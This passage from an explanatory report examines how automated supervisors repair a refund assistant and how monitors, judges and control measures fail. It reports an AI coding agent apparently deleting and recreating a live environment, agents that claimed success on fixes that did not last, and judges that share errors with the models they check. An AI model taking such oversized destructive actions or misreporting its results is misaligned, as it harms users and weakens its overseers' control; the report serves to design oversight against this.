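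### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof is correct, but it depends on undo being exact, which Chen and colleagues assume and do not prove. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a repair affects an application's own data or outside services. If a restart interrupts a payment, restoring the service's configuration doesn't complete the payment. In a live shop, exact undo may not be desirable, because customers keep placing orders during a repair and returning the whole system to its earlier state would erase those orders. STRATUS restores only the parts that its agents changed, which is more sensible but isn't the exact undo that the proof assumes.

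The proof also assumes that only the agents can change the system. A fault can spread while STRATUS is reading logs, and the number of customers can suddenly rise. Severity may then exceed its initial level even if every repair follows the rule.

The proof doesn't cover what happens during a transaction, but users experience it. In the faulty upgrade, the service's severity rose to 30 before returning to 15. The guarantee would hold even if a repair took the whole system down, as long as undo brought it back. The limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long they take. STRATUS could also retry up to nine times, and on AIOpsLab it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. Each failed attempt could make the service worse again. A company could also limit the severity allowed during a transaction, and abort a repair as soon as it exceeded that limit.

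Because STRATUS adds the three counts into one score, it can also accept a repair that fixes minor problems but causes a serious one. Suppose an alert counts for 1 and a broken service agreement for 3. A repair clears five alerts about slow internal reports but stops customers from paying, which breaks one agreement. The severity falls by 2, so STRATUS commits the repair. Requiring that none of the three counts gets worse would block this repair. But a repair could still fix one agreement and break a more important one, so the most important services need their own limits.

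The commit rule is also applied too early to detect some failures. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten current combinations of models and agent software, though not STRATUS, on 20 cloud repair tasks. After each repair, they kept traffic running for three minutes and checked whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time. Of the 1,948 failed attempts, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent declared success but didn't last.

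Fixing a fault often didn't remove the damage it had caused. In 507 of the failed attempts, duplicate or inconsistent records created by the fault remained at the end. Fu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes applied every step of the correct repair and still failed, because a backlog or damaged records kept the service from recovering. A supervisor therefore has to clean up after the original fault as well as after its own failed repairs.

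For the refund assistant, the most serious limitation is that wrong answers may never affect the severity score. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. All its components looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests returned errors, and STRATUS found the problem by checking those requests. A wrong refund returns no error, so the assistant could pay every customer who asked and its severity score would still be zero.

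The shop could use wrong refunds as its severity score, but it would have to estimate them from a sample. If it checked 100 conversations before a repair and 100 after, and committed the repair whenever the number of errors hadn't risen, a repair that increased the error rate from 2% to 3% would pass about 40% of the time by luck. Cloud alerts are noisy too, but comparing two readings works much better for a service that is plainly up or down. The shop would need a non-inferiority test instead, and many customers would receive their decisions before the test finished.

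### Checking before the irreversible step

Wang and colleagues tested what repair can achieve after an AI agent has already acted. In one of their 32 small tasks, the agent had to read a refund policy and update one of two orders. They ran each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted an error, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping the policy check. Every update left a permanent audit record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it but couldn't erase the record of the change.

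A run passed only if it ended in the right state (functionally correct) and the agent did nothing harmful along the way (safe). All versions used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Version | Functionally correct | Safe | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Monitoring and repair during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
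| The same, with the cause identified | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Repair after the run corrected the final state almost every time but left safety unchanged, because the harm had already happened. Monitoring during the run made 36 more runs safe. In the remaining 12 unsafe runs, the agent took an irreversible action before the monitor's next check.

The monitor caught all 72 planted errors and interrupted none of the 24 clean runs. A real monitor is unlikely to do so well. A monitor that caught only 54.8% of the failures, like the judge in Dubey's tests, would have made about 20 more runs safe instead of 36. Even a perfect monitor has to check at the right moment, so the refund assistant's monitor should run immediately before each payment, as the supervisors in *ReplayRCA* did, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

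### When bad memory has shaped later runs

Suppose the faulty sentence leads the assistant to refuse a valid refund on Monday and save a note that the customer made an unjustified claim. The shop restores the old instructions on Wednesday. On Friday, the same customer reports a broken lamp. The assistant reads the note, refuses a refund again and adds a second note about repeated unjustified claims. The instructions are correct, but the assistant now makes a mistake it didn't make before the repair. A supervisor that looked only at Friday's conversation might blame the restored instructions and write another repair.

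The simplest remedy is to restore the whole memory from before the faulty sentence went live. This removes both notes, but it also removes everything useful the assistant has learned since, such as a customer's new address or a promise to send a replacement. Deleting only the notes written while the faulty sentence was live would keep more of this information, but it would miss Friday's note, which was written after the rollback.

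To find both notes, the supervisor needs to know which runs read each note and what those runs wrote. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that keeps such records. It logs each action's source, destination and whether the action finished. It also labels information by how much the system should trust its source, and an agent can't act on less trusted information until a separate component has verified it. A dependency graph records which steps rely on which earlier ones. If a step fails, the software uses the graph to find the steps that depended on it, then rolls them back or replans them.

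The same approach could repair the refund assistant's memory:

1. Mark every note written under the faulty sentence as suspect.
2. Find the later runs that read a suspect note, and mark the notes they wrote as suspect too.
3. Repeat until no new notes turn up.
4. Rerun the affected conversations on the copy without the suspect notes, and compensate customers whose decisions were wrong.

The number of suspect notes can grow quickly. If three later runs read each note and each of those runs writes a new one, a single bad note leads to 81 notes in the fourth generation. Many of them may be correct, but they are all suspect because the log records only that the model read a note, not whether the note influenced its decision. Rerunning a conversation several times with and without the note would help to show whether it did.

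The trace can also miss damage. If the assistant emails its suspicion to an employee, who copies it into the order record, the log may no longer connect the record to the original note. On its next run, the assistant would read the suspicion as a fact from a trusted source.

SAFEFLOW's main experiments test whether the whole system keeps agents from acting on bad information. In 332 scenarios with deceptive content, such as misleading pop-ups, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. The experiments don't measure rollback separately, so they don't show how well SAFEFLOW recovers from errors.

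The shop can avoid much of this work by delaying changes to memory the same way it delays payments. During a canary release, the new version would write its notes to a separate memory that only it could read. Each customer stays with one version, so the assistant would still remember them. If the repair passed, the shop would add the notes to the main memory. If it failed, the shop would add only confirmed facts, such as a new address, and delete the rest.

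A bad repair can also corrupt the supervisor's own memory. The supervisor may have saved conversations from the faulty period as examples of correct decisions to use in later tests. If one of those examples is a wrongly refused refund, a future repair that correctly pays the customer will count as a regression. The supervisor should trace and recheck its test cases along with the assistant's notes.

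## How do automated repairs cause new failures?

Even a carefully tested repair can do harm if the supervisor itself is flawed. The supervisor may compare the system with a wrong reference, act on old information, have more permissions than it needs, or react to the effects of its own earlier repairs. The best-documented cases come from automation at large internet companies, and most of that automation contained no language model. They are still relevant because they were caused by bad timing, excessive permissions and missing checks, all of which can also occur in a supervisor built on a language model.

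### A wrong reference

In September 2010, many people could not reach Facebook for about two and a half hours, in the site's worst outage in more than four years. Facebook (2010) attributed the outage mainly to an automated system for correcting configuration values, the settings that programs read while they run. Facebook kept the master copy of each setting in a permanent store and temporary copies in a faster cache. If a program found an invalid value in the cache, it fetched a new copy from the store.

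This works when the cache is damaged, but it assumes that the master copy is right. The outage developed in four steps:

1. Facebook changed the master copy of one setting, and its software interpreted the new value as invalid.
2. Every program that used the setting saw the invalid value and tried to fix it by querying a group of databases.
3. Hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases, which began to return errors.
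4. The programs treated each error as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which led to more queries.

Correcting the original setting no longer stopped the queries, because the errors kept causing more of them. Facebook had to stop all traffic to the databases by turning off the site, and then let people back in slowly. It also switched off the automatic correction.

A refund supervisor could make the same mistake. Suppose an employee mistypes the refund policy's 30-day deadline as 3 days. The supervisor checks thousands of correct refunds against the new policy, marks them as wrong and writes a repair that makes the assistant refuse similar requests. Testing the repair on a copy wouldn't help if the test used the same policy to mark the decisions, because the repair would appear to fix thousands of failures and break nothing.

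The shop should therefore test a new policy before the supervisor uses it, for example on last month's decisions that people have already checked. If the policy turns a large share of them from right to wrong, someone should reread the policy. A sudden rise in failures across every kind of conversation is also a reason to pause repairs and check the reference. The monitor should distinguish a wrong value from a missing one, so if the order database doesn't respond, it should record the result as unknown, not as a failure.

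### Stale plans and competing automation

In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud division AWS, disrupted many other services that depend on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to software that managed DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The software automated configuration and was not an AI supervisor, but it separated planning from execution in much the same way.

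One component, the DNS Planner, monitored the servers that distribute DynamoDB's traffic and regularly wrote a new plan for their addresses. Three identical components, called DNS Enactors, put the plans into effect. They worked independently in different locations so that the service could survive the loss of one. The failure was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order:

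1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then began to update DynamoDB's endpoints (the named addresses that customers connect to) one by one.
2. A ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. B then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
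5. At the same time, A reached the main endpoint for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A had made its only check at the start, and the result was now out of date.
6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. But that plan was now in force, so the deletion removed every address for the endpoint.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. For almost three hours, customers and other AWS services could not open new connections to DynamoDB through the main endpoint, and the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

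Each update was a transaction, so no endpoint received half a plan. The fault was in the order in which the updates and the deletion ran. STRATUS's rule that only one agent at a time may change the system would have prevented this, but if that agent fails, there may be no other agent able to act.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a safeguard for systems where several processes can make changes. Each time the right to change something passes to another process, a number called the epoch increases, and the target rejects any write that carries an old epoch. The target has to check the epoch when the write happens, because a delayed process may never have received notice that another has replaced it. A write with a current epoch can still be wrong, so it still has to pass the usual tests. With such a check, the endpoint could have rejected A's plan in step 5. The clean-up could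 also have checked that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

At the refund shop, a repair can erase changes that employees publish while the supervisor is testing it. Suppose the supervisor spends a day testing a new sentence in version 12 of the instructions, while an employee publishes version 13 with special rules for Christmas returns. If the supervisor then installs its edited copy of version 12, the Christmas rules disappear. To prevent this, the release software should accept the repair only if version 12 is still live. Otherwise, the supervisor has to add its sentence to version 13 and repeat the test.

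### Excess authority

An agent with broad permissions can choose a repair that is much larger than the problem. Press reports describe such a case at AWS in December 2025, though Amazon disputes the cause. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes to a system used by customers. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the computing setup on which the system ran. The service interruption lasted 13 hours. The Standard's matching account also comes from the Financial Times, so it isn't independent confirmation.

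Amazon attributes the incident to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption was brief and affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It argues that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. In its reply, Amazon does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

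Accounts also differ on how often this has happened. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports a second outage involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon says that outage never affected AWS. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. These reports don't settle what caused the December interruption.

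The two explanations are partly compatible. Misconfigured access could explain why Kiro was able to delete an environment, while the press account concerns why it did. Excess permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but they matter more with an agent that chooses its own actions, because it may use a permission that most engineers would leave alone.

The main safeguard is to remove permissions that the supervisor doesn't need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a database incident in which the same failure could have affected both the original data and the recovery data. It argues that the damage an agent can cause depends on what it is able to do, and that a warning in its instructions doesn't reduce that damage.

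Deleting the refund assistant and rebuilding it from its original files would probably remove a faulty sentence. It would also erase the assistant's memory, including promises made to customers, and leave the shop without an assistant during the rebuild. The supervisor therefore shouldn't have a command for deleting the assistant, and the shop should keep backups in an account the supervisor can't change. Amazon now also requires peer review for access to live systems.

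### Repairs that respond to earlier repairs

After a repair, the monitor's data may still describe the system as it was before. If the supervisor reacts to that data, it corrects a problem it has already fixed.

Suppose the refund assistant pays 100 more refunds a day than the shop owes. Every day, the supervisor changes the instructions to correct the full error in its latest report, which is always one day old. The change takes effect the next day. A negative error means the assistant refuses refunds the shop owes.

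| Day | Actual error | Error in the report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | +100 | Stricter by 100 |
| 2 | 0 | +100 | Stricter by 100 |
| 3 | −100 | 0 | None |
| 4 | −100 | −100 | More lenient by 100 |
| 5 | 0 | −100 | More lenient by 100 |
| 6 | +100 | 0 | None |
| 7 | +100 | +100 | Stricter by 100 |

The first repair was exactly right, but the report on day 2 still showed the old error, so the supervisor corrected it again. The assistant now alternates between paying too much and refusing too much in a six-day cycle. If the reports were two days old, the swings would grow, with 400 excess payments on day 9 and 700 wrongful refusals on day 13.

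A similar oscillation occurred during the AWS disruption. According to AWS, new servers went into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Health checks then failed on parts of the load-balancing system that were working properly, so the automation took those parts out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the health-checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers ended the problem by switching off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy parts back into service.

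A cooldown is a period after each repair during which the supervisor may not make another. In the example, a one-day cooldown solves the problem. The supervisor makes its first repair, ignores the report on day 2, and finds on day 3 that the error is zero. The cooldown has to be longer than the delay in the data and leave enough time to collect new cases. If customers take five days to report a wrongful refusal, the supervisor should wait more than five days before it judges the repair by complaints. Rollbacks should be exempt, because a stop rule has to take effect at once, but each rollback should start a new cooldown.

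Smaller corrections also help. If the supervisor in the example corrects only half of the reported error each day, the actual error falls to zero on day 3, swings to 25 wrongful refusals and then shrinks toward zero. This works for adjustable settings, such as a payment limit, but is hard to do when the fix is a written instruction, which can't easily be applied by half.

A rate limit restricts how much the supervisor can change in a given time. After the October failure, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The refund shop could limit how many customers a supervisor may move to a new version in an hour, or how many memory notes it may delete in a day.

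Recovery work needs a limit too. When DynamoDB came back, another AWS system had to renew its connections with many physical servers. It tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Almost two hours after the original fault had ended, they restricted new work and began restarting some of the machines, which cleared the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends spreading retries out at random and reserving some capacity for recovery. In the refund shop, a supervisor rerunning thousands of old conversations should not take capacity from customers who are waiting for an answer.

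The third limit is a cap on successive repairs. For instance, the supervisor might stop and call a person after three repairs in a row fail to remove the same symptom. Current diagnosis methods misidentify the faulty step about half the time. If the three diagnoses were independent, all three would be wrong only about one time in eight, so three failures suggest a deeper mistake. The cap should count rollbacks and apply to the symptom rather than to a particular repair. Otherwise the supervisor could alternate between two versions or try reworded versions of the same bad repair indefinitely.

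Repeated repairs can also hide a fault, because the shop has to retrain its statistical alarm after a repair changes the assistant. If each repair makes the assistant refuse slightly more claims, each retraining resets the alarm's baseline to the higher refusal rate, and the increases can add up without triggering it. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, as Lonkar proposes for tests, would reveal the total increase.

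### Errors that the supervisor shares

A supervisor is most useful when it catches what the supervised system missed. If both use the same model or similar ones, they may misread a sentence in the same way. Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. This depends heavily on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in a million.

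Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a separate, heavily tested program. Twenty-three of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, but the programs failed together far more often than independence predicted. On some inputs, eight of them failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

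Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed an initial test. The expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail is:

expected joint failures = T × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

T is the number of inputs, here one million. P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Both are calculated from the programs' separate failure rates, assuming the programs fail independently. The formula predicted about 115 joint failures, but 429 occurred.

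Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this error.

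Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of all possible groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But 27 of the programs were flawless on these inputs, and any two of them in a group would always outvote the third program. Such groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844 groups without a failure. Of the 7,000 groups in which at least two programs had faults, only 22% had no failures. Voting removed many individual mistakes, but not those that most of a group shared. The experiment used only one specification.

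Other studies find that models share errors on very different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models make 568 predictions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems.

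| Source | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer (71 models) | 60% | 33% if they chose at random |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | How often failing models choose the same wrong answer | 87% | Not given |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation between the errors of two models, on average | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |
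| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from voting achieved by five programs | 44% | 100% if failures were independent |

In the legal test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Including weaker models in the vote may explain part of its lower accuracy.

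Choosing a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but also that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

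The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are often right. Goel and colleagues also found that judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

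These shared errors can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Suppose the refund shop believes its judge misses 10% of failures. If the misses were independent of the assistant's mistakes, 20 of the 200 daily failures would get through. But if 100 of the 200 come from a misreading of the policy that the judge shares, the judge misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others, for a total of 110. The shop can estimate how many failures get through by having people check a random sample of the conversations the judge approved.

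Combining different models helps somewhat. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. A different source of evidence probably helps more. A judge with access to the order record can catch an error that another model with only the conversation would miss, and a code check on the payment doesn't depend on a model's interpretation.

Besides taking a vote among checks, the refund shop can hold a payment when two of them disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This doesn't help when both checks make the same mistake.

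### Checks on the supervisor

Manipulated inputs can also mislead a supervisor, so its own conclusions should never be enough to change the live system. The shop can divide the work among three parts with separate permissions:

| Part | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Conversations, instructions and order records | Nothing |
| Repair writing | The diagnosis and the current instructions | A draft on the copy |
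| Release gateway, in ordinary code | The draft, test results and approvals | One marked section of the live instructions |

None of the three should be able to change the test cases, pass marks, stop rules or logs. With that restriction, a faulty diagnosis can still lead to a bad draft, but it can't install the draft or make the test easier to pass.

The gateway needs its own test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action. The shop should regularly submit a harmless repair marked "rejected" and confirm that it doesn't reach the live assistant.

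Investigators also need an unalterable log, as the Gartner analysts quoted by IT Brew recommend. A hash chain can make changes to the log visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate every later hash, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

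The supervisor's own reports can't show whether it is doing its job. The shop needs at least one health signal that the supervisor neither calculates nor controls. It could compare the refunds in the bank account with those in the order records, and have people check 50 random conversations a week. It could also add a few known failures to the monitor's input and see how many the monitor flags. If that number suddenly drops, a lack of alarms no longer means the assistant is healthy.

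The signal should cover a supervisor that gives wrong answers as well as one that stops responding. During the October disruption, AWS's customer support site had a fallback for failures in the system that supplied account information, but it activated only when that system returned no successful response. The system returned invalid information instead, so the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. A check that only confirms the refund supervisor is running would miss a similar fault.

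Updates to the supervisor need at least as much testing as its repairs, because one bad update can lead to many bad repairs. A new version can first run in shadow mode, where it writes repairs that nobody installs. Operators can then compare these with the old version's repairs, and run both versions on past incidents, including some where the right decision was to do nothing. The old version shouldn't be the only check on the new one, because the two probably share many errors.

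The test should also cover recovery. AWS is adding tests of the procedure that failed when it had to renew many server connections at once. The refund shop should practise switching off the supervisor, restoring the last good instructions and running the assistant on its own. Both Facebook and AWS had to disable automation to recover from their outages, so people need an off switch that works without the supervisor.

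### Who checks the checker?

These measures create more things that can fail. A second supervisor could watch the first, but the second might then need a third to watch it. Adding more language models soon stops helping if they share errors. In the earlier example, the first judge misses 110 failures, 100 of them because of the shared misreading. If a second judge shares that misreading and independently misses 10% of the other 10, 101 failures get through. A third judge reduces that only to about 100.

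The chain is more useful if each check is simpler than the thing it checks. A language model can look for unfair refusals, which are hard to define. A test program can compare the model's repair with the old version. The payment gateway, whose code an engineer can inspect fully, can enforce the limit on refunds. Simpler checks can't settle some questions, such as whether a refusal was fair, so the shop still depends on people who check samples of real decisions and have the authority to turn the supervisor off.

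A final check doesn't have to be perfect, but the shop should know which kind of error the check tends to make. Knight and Leveson checked the 27 programs in their experiment against another program, which might have shared a fault with all of them. Such a fault would have added to the shared errors they counted, so it could not have overturned their conclusion. A payment gateway can apply the same principle by holding a refund for human review when it can't read the order's value, so that a mistake only delays the refund.
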